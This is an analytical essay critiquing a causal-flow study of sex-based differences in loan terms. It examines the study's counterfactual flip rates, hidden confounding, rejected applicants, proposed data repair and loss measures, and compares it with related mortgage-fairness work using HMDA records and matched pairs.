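For Home Credit, the net effect of each swap on repayment depends on the default rate, which the paper does not report. If 8 percent of men default, giving them women's terms would change their repayment rate by 0.08 × 2.46 − 0.92 × 0.05, or about +0.15 percentage points. If 8 percent of women default, giving them men's terms would change theirs by 0.08 × 0.22 − 0.92 × 0.25, or about −0.21 points. The share of defaulting men who would repay (2.46 percent) is larger than the share of repaying women who would default (0.25 percent)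 mostly because defaulters are a much smaller group than repayers. In percentage points, the two swaps change repayment rates by similar amounts in opposite directions, as one would expect if higher payments or larger loans make default slightly more likely for everyone.

Majumdar and colleagues point out that their German results agree with the earlier linear study, and take this as support for their validity. The results do agree, as the linear model had men's repayment rising from 70 to 72 percent on women's terms. But both studies use the same thousand loans and the same faulty sex column, which counts single men as women.

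### A test against known equations

The preprint tests the method on 5,000 simulated borrower records generated from known equations. Each record includes sex, age, education, income, savings, loan amount, duration and an outcome. The simulated bank favours women by lending them 2 units more than comparable men, for 5 units longer.

In a balanced version of the data, the flow underestimated the size of the direct gaps for women treated as men. It estimated −1.62 for amount, against a true −2.00, and −4.25 for duration, against −5.00. In a version with more men than women and more defaults than repayments, the estimates were −1.55 and −3.75. For men treated as women in that version, the flow overestimated the size of the gaps, at 2.21 and 5.45. Its estimates of the total gaps were closer. For women treated as men in the balanced data, it estimated −1.91 for amount, against a true −1.95, and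 −4.44 for duration, against −4.94. It estimated a flip rate of 0.19 for defaulting women, against a true 0.18.

The flow can learn a causal model of this kind from a few thousand records, though its estimate of the direct gap can be off by a quarter. Such errors matter more when the gap is small. In Home Credit, the direct gap in credit is about 800 rupees on loans of more than 560,000, so even its sign could be an artefact of the fitted network.

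The simulation cannot test the assumptions behind the method, because its designers built the data to satisfy them. The simulated bank uses only information recorded in the file, every applicant has an outcome, and each borrower's luck stays the same under different terms. Real lending data may violate all of these conditions.

### Hidden causes of terms and repayment

Majumdar and colleagues argue that factors unknown to the bank could distort only the direct measures. Whether they are right depends on what the hidden factor influences. The following table assumes that it is unrelated to sex and influences two of the three other variables:

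| The hidden factor influences | Total gap in terms | Direct gap in terms | Flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariates and repayment | Correct | Correct | Unaffected |
| Covariates and terms | Correct on average | Distorted | Distorted |
| Terms and repayment | Correct | Correct | Distorted, both total and direct |

In the top row, even the direct measures remain valid. Among borrowers of the same sex with the same covariates, the terms are unrelated to the hidden factor, so comparing people with different terms is valid. The bottom row is the serious case, because the total flip rate depends on the effect of terms on repayment as much as the direct flip rate does.

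Suppose that half of a bank's borrowers have unstable jobs, which the loan officers know about but don't record in the file. To keep payments low, the officers give long loans to 80 percent of these borrowers and to 20 percent of the others. Borrowers with unstable jobs default 20 percent of the time and the others 5 percent, regardless of the loan's length. In the records, 17 percent of the long loans and 8 percent of the short ones end in default, so long loans appear to double the risk. If the bank also tends to give men longer loans than women, the method will measure that gap correctly but wrongly treat the longer loans as a cause of the men's defaults.

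The paper rules this case out by taking the view of a bank that has recorded everything it used to set the terms. The claim that the total measures are safe holds for such a bank. Neither public file meets this condition. The German file has no income column, and the Home Credit analysis uses nine covariates and omits the amount of income, so anyone who works with these files is in the position of an outside auditor.

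Majumdar and colleagues suggest that later versions could use a newer kind of flow that allows for hidden factors. *DeCaFlow* (Almodóvar, Javaloy and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method. The analyst must include the hidden factor in the causal graph, and the network then learns from the recorded data alone. DeCaFlow correctly estimates every effect that can be derived from the graph by do-calculus, Judea Pearl's rules for deriving causal effects from observational data. Where those rules are not enough, it uses proxy variables, which are recorded traces of the hidden factor. If the hidden factor is job instability, the proxies might be the number of employers in the past five years or a history of late phone bills. The method can also estimate individual counterfactuals wherever the corresponding average effect can be estimated.

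Lending data would be hard to fit into this scheme. DeCaFlow works on continuous variables, a restriction that *Spatial Deconfounder* (2025) lists as a limit of such methods. Loan amounts and durations are close enough to continuous, but default is a yes-or-no outcome. The analyst must also know that the hidden factor exists, which variables it influences and which columns are good proxies for it. An auditor who suspects that loan officers used unrecorded information may not know any of this.

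An easier step is to ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) measures this strength with ρ, the assumed correlation between the unobserved factors behind the treatment and those behind the outcome. The analyst fixes ρ, trains a flow, estimates the average effect and repeats the process for other values of ρ. If the harm from larger loans vanished at a modest ρ, the finding that men's terms hurt them would be weak. The method estimates average effects, not flip rates, but the net change in repayment is an average effect and, for most purposes, the more useful figure.

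*Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) introduces "deconfounding flows," which, despite their name, correct only for recorded confounders and assume that there are no unrecorded ones. They estimate how outcomes would be distributed if everyone received a given treatment, so they don't show what would happen to a particular borrower.

### Loans the bank refused

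Both files contain only loans the lender granted. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that such data miss any discrimination that occurred before borrower and lender agreed on terms. The missing applicants can also distort the measured effect of loan terms, even when the file records everything the lender used to set those terms.

Suppose that half of all applicants have good references and half request a large loan, with no connection between the two. Borrowers with good references default on 4 percent of small loans and 8 percent of large ones. Borrowers without them default on 12 percent of small loans and 24 percent of large ones. A large loan doubles everyone's risk of default. The bank grants every small loan and every large loan requested by a man, but it grants a woman a large loan only if she has good references.

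| Granted loans | Default rate, small loans | Default rate, large loans |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8% | 16% |
| Women | 8% | 8% |

An analyst without access to the references would conclude that large loans harm men and leave women unaffected. The method would then lead the analyst to recommend smaller loans for men, even though the bank's actual offence was refusing women. German Credit shows a similar pattern, in which men gain on net under women's terms and women see no net change under men's terms. The counts are so small that chance could also produce this pattern.

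Rejections are harder to correct for than missing columns, because nobody observes the outcome of a loan that was never made. A bank could learn these outcomes by approving some applicants it would normally reject, but a public dataset of past loans does not contain them.

### A man's loan on a woman's income

In the total swap, the woman gets a loan based on a man's income but keeps her own income. The total flip rate therefore describes a bank that gives women the same loans as men while women continue to earn less. It does not describe her life as a man, in which she would also have had the higher income, or a bank that ignores sex, which would lend her the same amount as before.

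That is a sensible question about a possible policy, but a poor test for discrimination. Suppose the bank in the worked example ignores sex, so its loan equation is 2 + 0.2X + v. A man with an income of 36 and v = 0 receives 9.2. As a woman he would have earned 30 and received 8. With his own income of 36, the smaller loan raises his repayment probability from 0.85 to 0.88. If his luck stays the same, about 19 percent of such men who defaulted would have repaid on a woman's terms. Under the paper's criterion, this bank has potentially discriminated against men, even though it ignores sex. The same result appears wherever men earn more, lenders offer larger loans to people with higher incomes, and larger loans raise the risk of default.

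The direct flip rate avoids this problem. In Home Credit, it is 1.36 percent for defaulting men, compared with 2.46 percent for the total swap, so about 45 percent of the apparent harm to men disappears when their covariates stay fixed. In German Credit, both rates are 12.33 percent, which corresponds to nine men.

The total swap also weakens overlap, because it pairs each woman's own covariates with the terms of someone whose covariates differ. In Home Credit, it can pair the price of her goods with a loan suited to a more expensive purchase. If lenders rarely grant such loans, the network has few or no real cases to learn the result from, but it still returns an answer. An analyst could check this by counting, for each woman, the real borrowers with similar covariates whose terms were close to the imagined ones, and setting aside the women who have hardly any such matches.

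### Is a zero total gap just equal terms on average?

Majumdar and colleagues compare a total gap of zero to demographic parity, the rule that decisions should not differ between groups. If the two are the same, the causal model adds nothing to this part of the test. Whether they are the same depends on how one resolves the older dispute about counterfactual fairness.

Rosenblatt and Witter argued that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent. A counterfactually fair rule depends only on unobserved factors that are independent of sex, so its decisions must have the same distribution for men and women, which is demographic parity. Conversely, they take any rule that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as the unobserved factor. A decision that repeats this factor cannot change when sex changes, so it is counterfactually fair.

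Ricardo Silva, a co-author of the original 2017 paper, objects in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that calling a number an unobserved factor does not make it one. His counterexample can be applied to loans. Suppose a bank scores each applicant by how many standard deviations her income is above or below the average for her own sex, and sets the loan by that score. Men and women then receive the same distribution of loans. But a woman would have received the same loan as a man only if she would have held the same position among men as she holds among women. If the correlation between the two positions is 0.5, a woman two standard deviations above the average for women would, as a man, typically be only one standard deviation above the average for men, and would have received a smaller loan. No data can reveal this correlation, because no one's income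 can be observed both as a man and as a woman. Silva accepts that parity can imply counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions, but he attributes the result to those assumptions.

A causal flow makes such an assumption when it keeps each borrower's position fixed. With a single loan term and no covariates, every borrower's total gap under a flow that fits the data would therefore be zero exactly when men's and women's terms have the same distribution. This equivalence fails even under that assumption once the model includes covariates, as it does in the study. Suppose men and women both have incomes spread evenly from 20 to 40, and the bank lends a man 0.2 times his income and a woman 12 minus 0.2 times hers. Both groups then have loans spread evenly from 4 to 8, but a woman with an income of 40 receives 4 and would have received 8 as a man. So Rosenblatt and Witter are right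 that a total gap of zero for every borrower implies equal distributions, and Silva is right that the converse is false.

An average gap of zero requires only that the groups' averages be equal. Suppose, without covariates this time, that women's loans are spread evenly from 4 to 12 and men's from 6 to 10. Both average 8, so the average total gap is zero. But the women with the smallest loans would gain 2 as men, and those with the largest would lose 2. If the women with large loans are the ones who default, smaller loans could lead some of them to repay, and the total flip rate would be above zero even though the average gap is zero.

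The analyst can use averages to check the network. In a large sample, the average total gap for women should equal the difference between men's and women's average loans, and the average total gap for men should be the same size with the opposite sign. If either average differs from this, the network has fitted the data badly. The published gaps of +7,834 and −6,779 rupees are medians, which can differ in size even when the fit is good.

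## Giving men the terms women receive: a proposed remedy

A model trained on a bank's past loans will reproduce any unfairness in their terms. Majumdar and colleagues therefore also use their network to repair the records, proposing a corrected dataset for training lending models and a risk score that does not depend on the terms each borrower received. In both Home Credit and German Credit, the repair gives men the terms women receive, because the flip rates suggested that more men would then repay.

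### A corrected dataset

The analyst first decides which group the old terms harmed. Call it s⁻, and the other group s⁺. The corrected dataset keeps every record from s⁺ as it is. For each borrower in s⁻, it keeps the protected attribute and the covariates, but it replaces the terms with those from the total swap and the outcome with the network's estimate under those terms:

D_fair = {(s, x, z, y) for borrowers in s⁺} ∪ {(s, x, z*, y*) for borrowers in s⁻}

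Here z* = Z(s⁺, X(s⁺)), and y* is the estimated outcome under z* for the same borrower with unchanged covariates. In the worked example, a man with an income of 36 who defaulted on a loan of 11.2 could enter the corrected dataset with the same income and a repaid loan of 9.

Majumdar and colleagues say the correction ensures that the group's repayment rate does not fall:

P(y* = 1 | s⁻) ≥ P(y = 1 | s⁻)

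The formula doesn't guarantee that a group's repayment rate will hold up under the other group's terms, so the analyst has to pick a group for which the estimates show that it would. In German Credit, either group meets this condition, since men's terms would leave the women's repayment rate unchanged. An analyst could therefore have corrected the data by raising women's loans instead of cutting men's. In Home Credit, however, slightly fewer women would probably repay on men's terms.

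Majumdar and colleagues describe the harmed group as the group that received worse terms without a better outcome. Men received larger and longer loans, so they fit that description only if a larger loan is a worse one. The remedy leaves the women's records unchanged, even though the same analysis found that women got worse terms that repayment did not justify.

Using the total swap causes another problem. After the correction, the man in the worked example has an income of 36 and a loan of 9. A woman with the same income and the same unobserved factor for the loan (v = 1) has a loan of 10.2. The bank originally lent him 1 more than her, but in the corrected records he gets 1.2 less. A model trained on these records would learn to lend men less than women who earn the same.

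Something similar would happen in Home Credit. The total swap would cut men's credit, leaving a man with roughly 7,600 rupees less than a woman with his characteristics. The direct swap would instead have raised men's credit slightly and closed the gap between comparable borrowers, though lending law determines whether a bank may use sex to set terms at all.

### Risk scores on women's terms

An ordinary risk score estimates the probability of default from the applicant's characteristics and the loan terms, P(Y = 0 | X, Z). Leaving out the terms does not remove their influence. If men's loans made them default more often, a model that sees only characteristics will blame the extra defaults on the characteristics those men share. Majumdar and colleagues instead estimate each applicant's default probability under many different terms and take the average:

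R_fair(x, s) = E over z′ ~ π(Z) of P(Y = 0 if the terms were z′), for an applicant with covariates x and attribute s

The terms z′ come from π(Z), the distribution of terms that the favoured group s⁺ received. In the experiments, women were the favoured group, so everyone's terms came from the women's distribution.

Suppose that women's loans in the worked example are 7, 8 and 9 in equal numbers. A man with an income of 36 has a default probability of 20 percent on his own loan of 11.2. On the women's loans it would be 10, 12 and 14 percent, so his fair score is the average, 12 percent. The score compares applicants on the same loan terms, but it predicts default accurately only if the bank lends on women's terms. If the bank still lends him 11.2, his chance of default remains 20 percent.

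Giving men women's loan terms lowered men's estimated risk in both datasets, and more so in German Credit. This narrows the gap between the sexes in Home Credit, where men had the higher risk scores, but widens it in German Credit, where men's scores were already lower. The German comparison is of little use, though, because the dataset's label for women also covers single men.

### Why both losses fall

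To check whether the corrected dataset helps everyone, Majumdar and colleagues calculate one loss for the bank and one for the borrower, where lower is better for both. The bank's loss is the default probability times the amount of the loan. The borrower's loss is the interest. With y as the probability of repayment, the extended version of the paper defines them as follows:

- Bank's expected loss: average of (1 − y) × amount
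- Borrower's expected interest, German Credit: average of y × amount × 10/100 × months/12
- Borrower's expected interest, Home Credit: average of regular payment × 12 × 15 − amount

The German file has no interest rates, so the calculation assumes 10 percent a year for every loan. The Home Credit data have neither a rate nor a duration, so it assumes that every loan lasts 15 years. The bank's loss also assumes that a bank recovers nothing from a borrower who defaults. These are the results, in rupees for Home Credit and marks for German Credit:

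| | Bank's expected loss | Borrower's expected interest |
|---|---|---|
| Home Credit, women | 586,693 | 290,209 |
| Home Credit, men on their own terms | 576,590 | 422,114 |
| Home Credit, men on women's terms | 568,157 | 391,111 |
| German Credit, women | 1,221 | 312 |
| German Credit, men on their own terms | 1,164 | 496 |
| German Credit, men on women's terms | 940 | 394 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the adjusted terms benefit both banks and male borrowers. But their two measures, the bank's loss and the borrower's interest, would fall even if the new terms didn't change anyone's repayment. If every loan shrinks by a fifth and repayment probabilities and durations stay the same, the bank's loss and the interest in the German data both shrink by a fifth. So does the interest in the Home Credit data, if the regular payment falls in proportion to the loan.

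The German result is close to what smaller, shorter loans alone would produce. The earlier linear model by Kanubala and colleagues estimated that women's terms would cut men's loan amounts by 16 percent and durations by 9 percent. If those cuts applied evenly to every man and nobody's repayment changed, the bank's loss would fall by 16 percent and the interest by about 24 percent. The reported falls are 19 and 21 percent. The linear model is only a rough guide to the network's estimates, but by this comparison better repayment explains little of the result.

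The average Home Credit loss of 576,590 rupees is inconsistent with the formula used to calculate it. If 8 percent of men defaulted, the defaulted loans would have to average about 7.2 million rupees. If loans in general were that large, interest of 422,114 rupees over 15 years would imply a rate below half a percent a year. The loss figure would make sense if it were the average size of the defaulted loans alone, or if repaid and defaulted loans had been confused in the calculation. In either case, it mostly measures loan size. It falls by 1.5 percent under women's terms, and the median cut in men's credit is about 1.2 percent of the original figure.

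The interest measures have problems of their own:

- **Default looks like a saving.** The German formula counts interest only on loans that borrowers repay. A man who defaults therefore pays no interest and gets the best possible score, while a man whom the new terms save from default gets a worse one.
- **A longer loan can look cheaper.** The Home Credit formula treats every loan as lasting 15 years. If the lender lowers a borrower's payments by stretching the loan over more years, the formula shows a saving, although he may pay more interest in total.

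Interest is also the bank's income, which the bank's loss leaves out. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes it in a simplified example that also uses German Credit. For a loan of amount A at interest rate r, with repayment probability p, the bank's expected gain is:

p × r × A − (1 − p) × A

Suppose a loan of 3,000 marks runs for two years at 10 percent a year, so that r is 0.2, and the chance of default is 5 percent at every loan size.

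| Loan | Bank's expected loss | Borrower's expected interest | Bank's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 150 | 570 | 420 |
| 2,400 | 120 | 456 | 336 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both of the paper's measures improve with every cut, while the bank earns less and the borrower has less money to use. In the reported German figures, the expected loss on men exceeds the expected interest by 668 marks per loan on their own terms and by 546 marks on women's terms. By these figures, the bank would do better not to lend to men at all, partly because the data contain a far higher share of bad loans than the bank really had.

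### A case where the borrowers paid more

The extended version also applies the remedy to the 5,000 simulated records. In these records, the bank gives women larger and longer loans than comparable men, and about a fifth of the women who defaulted would have repaid on men's terms. The remedy therefore changes only the women's records. In the balanced data, the bank's loss on women falls from 4.14 to 3.14, but women's expected interest rises from 0.36 to 0.55. In the unbalanced data, the loss falls from 3.49 to 2.39 and the interest rises from 0.30 to 0.47.

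Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that this benefits the bank but not the women. They suggest this happens because their approach is not guaranteed to be optimal. If the simulation used the German version of the interest formula, that formula is the more likely cause. Women who stop defaulting start paying interest, and the formula counts that as harm to them, even though their loans are smaller and shorter. The amounts are also abstract numbers that can be negative, so the sizes of these changes mean little.

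The remedy therefore looks good for men in the real files, where few outcomes change and interest falls along with loan size, but bad for women in the simulation, where many more outcomes change. But if the new terms are fair because they help borrowers avoid default, the simulated women gained far more from them than the real men did.

### What the borrower could have done with the money

When larger loans raise the risk of default, a test based on repayment favours smaller loans. The woman in the worked example has a repayment probability of 0.77 on her loan of 9. It would be 0.88 on a loan of 5, and she could not default if she received no loan.

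The same gap in loan terms can count as unfair to both sexes. Women get smaller loans, which is unfair to them if a loan is a benefit. If a loan is a risk, the gap is unfair to men, who get larger loans and default more often. Majumdar and colleagues report both kinds of unfairness, but their proposed remedy addresses only the unfairness to men. They write that treating all applicants "conservatively as females" may benefit both banks and applicants.

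A smaller loan helps a man only if the lower risk of default is worth more to him than the use of the extra money, and their measures leave out this comparison. In the worked example, cutting a man's loan from 11.2 to 9 raises his chance of repaying by about 6 percentage points. If defaulting would be as bad for him as losing 10, the lower risk is worth about 0.6 to him. The cut then helps him only if having the extra 2.2 to spend or invest was worth less than 0.6 after interest. A test that measures only repayment in effect treats the extra money as worthless.

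An experiment with microfinance borrowers shows how far repayment and welfare can diverge. Field, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Does the Classic Microfinance Model Discourage Entrepreneurship Among the Poor?*, studied 845 clients of a Kolkata lender that lends to women. They randomly assigned 169 groups of five clients to one of two contracts. One required repayments to start two weeks after the loan, as is usual in microfinance, while the other allowed two months. The total interest was the same.

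Clients with the grace period were more than three times as likely to default. But nearly three years after the loan, their weekly business profits were 41 percent higher than other clients', and their household income was 19.5 percent higher. Field and colleagues attribute both results to investments the extra time made possible. Clients with the grace period put about 6 percent more of the loan into their businesses and were more than twice as likely to start a new business. These investments paid well but tied up money that clients might need in a bad month. One tailoring household bought a sewing machine with the loan and finished repaying 24 weeks late, which German Credit would code as a bad loan.

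If a lender gave the grace period only to men, men would default more, and many of those who defaulted would have repaid on women's terms. Men would therefore count as the harmed group under the repayment test, and the corrected dataset would remove the grace period. The experiment shows that a change in terms can raise both default and borrowers' income. But it concerns the timing of payments on small business loans, so it does not show that larger consumer loans make borrowers better off.

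Field and colleagues estimated that the lender could break even by offering existing clients a choice between the regular contract at 17.5 percent interest and the grace period at 37 percent. But with even modest moral hazard, or if the grace period attracted riskier new clients, no such pair of contracts would break even.

Evidence on loan size is more mixed. Bryan, Karlan and Osman (2024), in *Big Loans to Small Businesses*, found that larger loans to entrepreneurs had a small average effect on profits. They used machine learning and psychometric data to sort the entrepreneurs into four groups by how much the larger loan seemed likely to help them. The original article reported that profits rose by 8,611 Egyptian pounds in the top group and fell by 8,180 in the bottom group. In November 2025, the researchers published a corrigendum that fixed an error in their code. It reduced the top group's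 gain to 6,534 pounds and the bottom group's loss to 4,571 pounds, and the loss is no longer statistically significant.

Reducing loan sizes for a whole group would therefore take the gains away from borrowers who use larger loans well, and the evidence that it would protect the others is weaker than it first appeared. An average may not show these lost gains. A flip rate may not either, because a borrower who repays either loan counts as unaffected, even if the larger one would have doubled his profits.

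Some research on algorithmic fairness measures borrowers' welfare directly. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) defines a group's welfare as the expected utility of its members, where each borrower's utility from a loan can depend on whether he repays it. A rejected applicant gets zero utility, so refusing loans cannot raise a group's welfare unless those loans would have hurt it. The model also assumes that a loan does not make a borrower worse off on average, because otherwise he would not apply. That assumption is doubtful if Bryan and colleagues are right that some entrepreneurs are overoptimistic and take on too much risk with larger loans. The definition would still be usable without the assumption, but someone would have to estimate which loans do harm.

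Whether the remedy helps borrowers also depends on how their interests relate to the lender's. *Are computational interventions to advance fair lending robust to different modeling choices* examines how conclusions about fairness measures change with assumptions such as whether lenders' and consumers' interests align, whether all consumers want the same thing, and whether a lender can vary the terms instead of only approving or refusing. Measures that seem to help consumers under one set of assumptions can harm them under another. Majumdar and colleagues' claim that both sides benefit relies on aligned interests and uniform preferences, because it assumes that the bank wants fewer defaults and that every man wants a smaller loan with less interest.

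They are less confident in their discussion than in their results, and say that their method is not guaranteed to be optimal. They note that banks may prioritise repayment while applicants want lower interest rates. They ask what policy would be fair to everyone affected, and call for policies that balance these interests. A lower rate would make the same loan cheaper, but the German calculation holds the rate at 10 percent, so under their remedy men can save interest only by borrowing less or for a shorter time.

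In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) studied the trade-off between access to credit and default in low- and moderate-income areas of the United States. A single credit score cut-off misses a larger share of people who would have repaid in those areas than elsewhere. A separate cut-off for those areas narrows the difference considerably, but it also accepts more people who go on to default. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a loan benefits someone who repays it and how much a default harms someone who doesn't.

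## American mortgage records: acceptance of offers and matched pairs

Home Credit and the German bank recorded whether borrowers repaid, but the main public source on American mortgages has no repayment data, so a study using it needs another way to judge loan terms. Majumdar and colleagues ran their causal flow on mortgages from New York and Texas and looked at whether approved applicants took the loan. An earlier study paired each Black applicant with a white applicant whose file looked similar, without using a causal model.

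### What the records contain

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires American mortgage lenders, with few exceptions, to report every application they receive. About 4,768 lenders filed records for 2025, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available*. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, count 415.3 million applications from 2004 to 2023 and note that identifying possible discrimination was one of the law's original purposes.

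A record gives the loan's amount and purpose, the property's location, the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex and income, and the lender's decision. It can also give up to three reasons for a denial, which is why *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) used the records to test language models as underwriters.

The 2017 files, which Majumdar and colleagues used, leave out much of what a lender considers. The official list of columns, *2017 LAR Data Fields* from FFIEC (a council of federal bank regulators), includes no credit score, debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio, duration or interest rate. The only price is the rate spread, which is the difference between the loan's annual percentage rate and a market benchmark. For an ordinary first mortgage, lenders reported it only if it reached 1.5 percentage points. If a bank had charged men the benchmark rate and women one point more on such loans, the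 difference would not appear in the file.

Lenders began to report credit scores, the two ratios and discount points in 2018, as Popick (2022) explains in *Did Minority Applicants Experience Worse Lending Outcomes in the Mortgage Market?* Discount points are fees that a borrower pays up front for a lower interest rate. The public files still omit credit scores.

No version of the records shows what happened after the loan was made. Elzayn and colleagues therefore linked the records to the files of companies that collect mortgage payments, using the date, amount, ZIP code and other details of each loan. To do this, they needed a confidential version of the mortgage records that is open to users within the Federal Reserve System. Depending on the year, they found a unique match for 47 to 67 percent of the payment files. In the final sample of 39.3 million loans, 8.3 percent of Black borrowers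 and 2.3 percent of white borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within two years. They studied approvals and denials, not loan terms.

### New York and Texas

Majumdar and colleagues used 166,637 records from New York and 399,354 from Texas. The 2017 files have eight codes for what happened to an application, and the study kept two of them. The outcome is 1 if the lender made the loan and 0 if the lender approved the application but the applicant did not take the loan. The loan terms are the amount and the preapproval status. These are the median changes in the amount, with flip rates for the total swap:

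| Swap | Total gap | Direct gap | Decliners who would accept | Accepters who would decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, women as men | +$30,000 | +$7,000 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| New York, men as women | −$30,000 | −$6,000 | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Texas, women as men | +$19,000 | +$3,000 | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Texas, men as women | −$20,000 | −$4,000 | 3.0% | 0.2% |

The direct effect accounts for less than a quarter of the gap for women in New York and about a sixth in Texas. The rest comes through covariates such as income. Restricting the test to loans that an equalized-odds predictor would have approved changed little, leaving total gaps of $28,000 in New York and $21,000 in Texas.

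The flip rates imply that giving women men's terms would barely change acceptance. If 5 percent of approved women in New York declined their loans, 2.2 percent of those women would accept on men's terms, and 0.4 percent of the women who had accepted would decline. The acceptance rate would fall by about 0.3 percentage points in New York and about 0.2 points in Texas.

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that banks set more conservative terms for women. They argue that the difference is hard to justify, because larger loans would not make women less likely to accept.

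### Who chose the amount

That conclusion holds only if the bank set the terms. Majumdar and colleagues describe the amount and the preapproval status as decisions within the bank's authority, but the preapproval column records whether the applicant requested a preapproval, according to the CFPB's reporting instructions for 2017, *Appendix A to Part 1003* (2018). A separate code covers lenders that have no preapproval program and loans for anything other than buying a home.

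It is harder to tell whether the lender or the applicant determined the loan amount. Under the reporting instructions for home purchase loans, lenders report the principal if the loan went ahead, and the amount applied for if they denied the application or the applicant withdrew it. No record contains both the amount requested and the amount offered. A home buyer typically picks a house, decides how much of her savings to put down and applies for the rest, so in many cases the recorded amount is probably what she requested. If so, the gap could come from women buying cheaper homes or making larger down payments rather than from the lender.

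British data show how such a gap can arise. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK lenders, found in *An empirical analysis of pricing differences by demographic characteristics* (2025) that women's mortgages have similar interest rates and loan-to-value ratios to men's, but that women have lower household incomes and cheaper properties. At the same loan-to-value ratio, a cheaper home means a smaller loan. The FCA thinks these differences probably reflect wider inequalities, such as the gender pay gap.

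A lender can still influence what people ask for. If a loan officer tells a woman she can afford a loan of at most $250,000, she may look for a cheaper house and apply for that amount. The file will then show a request that the bank granted in full.

The cases in which the lender clearly did change the amount are the ones that the study handles worst. Suppose that three women each apply for $300,000:

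- The bank offers the first woman $250,000 and she takes it. The lender reports a completed loan of $250,000, so her outcome is 1.
- The bank offers the second woman $250,000 and she turns it down. The instructions treat a refused counteroffer as a denial, so the study drops her.
- The bank approves the third woman's full $300,000 and she never replies. Her outcome is 0.

In the sample, every applicant whose loan the bank cut accepted the smaller amount. A network trained on these records cannot learn that cuts lead applicants to refuse, because the study excludes everyone who refused one. Utah's Credit Unions' *Data Collection Guide* (2023), written for the later reporting rules, treats counteroffers the same way. An applicant who refuses one is recorded with the amount she applied for, so the size of the lender's offer is also missing.

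Couples create another problem. The 2017 files have separate columns for the applicant and a co-applicant, and Majumdar and colleagues removed the co-applicant's, so an application from a married couple counts as a man's or a woman's according to whose name comes first. Suppose that 60 percent of the applications with a man's name first come from couples, compared with 30 percent of those with a woman's name first, and that couples borrow $100,000 more than single people. The average gap between "men" and "women" will be $30,000 even if single men and single women borrow the same amount. Most of that gap will look indirect, because the income column records what the lender relied on, which for a couple can include both salaries. This would produce the pattern in the table, a large total gap and a small direct one, without any unequal treatment by the lender.

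### What acceptance can show

Even if the bank did choose the terms, acceptance would be a weak test of whether they were fair, because people accept poor offers when they have no better ones. Suppose a bank charges women half a point more than men with the same finances. The men accept because the rate is good, and the women accept because no other bank will lend to them. Women who took the loan at the higher rate would also take it at the men's rate, so almost no outcomes would flip and the test would not detect the harm.

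A refusal is also ambiguous, because the applicant may have found a cheaper loan or the seller may have backed out. The 2017 instructions use the same code for an applicant who fails to respond to the approval in time.

Acceptance also doesn't address the bank's likely reason for lending less, which is fear of default. A woman's willingness to borrow another $30,000 is no evidence that she could repay it. Majumdar and colleagues recognize this, and their mortgage results lead them to use the Home Credit and German Credit datasets to ask whether differences in repayment would justify the gap.

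In *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, Meehan and Park (2025) analyzed more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024, controlling for characteristics of the applicant, loan, lender and neighborhood. Black borrowers were 25 percent more likely than white borrowers to reject an approved loan, 78 percent more likely to be denied, 41 percent more likely to leave an application incomplete and 13 percent more likely to withdraw one. A study that keeps only approved applications misses the last three differences. Black borrowers may reject more loans because they get worse offers or because more of their purchases fall through, and the acceptance code is the same in both cases.

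### Pairs of similar applications

Ghoba and Colaner (2021), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization*, looked for counterfactuals among real applicants. They used home purchase applications from 2019, when the public records included interest rates and the two ratios. The data had 362,652 applications from Black applicants, of which lenders approved 76.7 percent, and 2,824,322 from non-Hispanic white applicants, of which they approved 89.8 percent.

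For each Black application, they searched for a white one that matched it on every other recorded variable: sex, state, loan type, lien status, income, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. Exact matches on income would be rare, so they grouped the numerical variables into bands. The limits of the income bands were $32,000, $53,000, $107,000 and $374,000. They found matches for 339,849 Black applications, or 94 percent. They used the interest rate on the matched white application as an estimate of the rate the Black applicant would have received if white.

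To check the matching, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict an applicant's race from the other features. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, so the matched features carried little information about race.

Ghoba and Colaner wanted to train models that predict interest rates and approvals fairly. In one version, they added a randomization step. For each pair in the training data, they flipped a coin and, on heads, exchanged the two applicants' interest rates. If a Black applicant paid 4.5 percent and the white partner 4.2 percent, the exchange gives the Black applicant 4.2. After many such coin flips, race no longer has any connection with the rate in the training data. They compared four algorithms:

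1. Train on all features, including race.
2. Leave out race.
3. Leave out race and train on the matched pairs only.
4. Do the same as in algorithm 3, and also randomize the rates within pairs.

They measured unfairness on matched pairs that they had kept out of the training data, without randomizing them. With ŷ(b) and ŷ(w) for the model's predictions for the Black and white members of a pair, the measure is:

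unfairness = average of |ŷ(b) − ŷ(w)|

These are the results for interest rates, where the error is the root mean square error and all figures are in percentage points:

| Algorithm | Linear model, unfairness | Linear model, error | Random forest, unfairness | Random forest, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All features | 0.112 | 0.910 | 0.032 | 0.772 |
| 2. No race | 0.024 | 0.911 | 0.032 | 0.772 |
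| 3. Matched, no race | 0.023 | 0.865 | 0.030 | 0.763 |
| 4. Matched, no race, randomized | 0.022 | 0.865 | 0.022 | 0.758 |

On a $200,000 loan, the linear model's unfairness falls from about $225 to about $44 of interest a year. Nearly all of that drop comes from leaving out race. For the random forest, leaving out race makes no difference, and most of the improvement comes from randomization.

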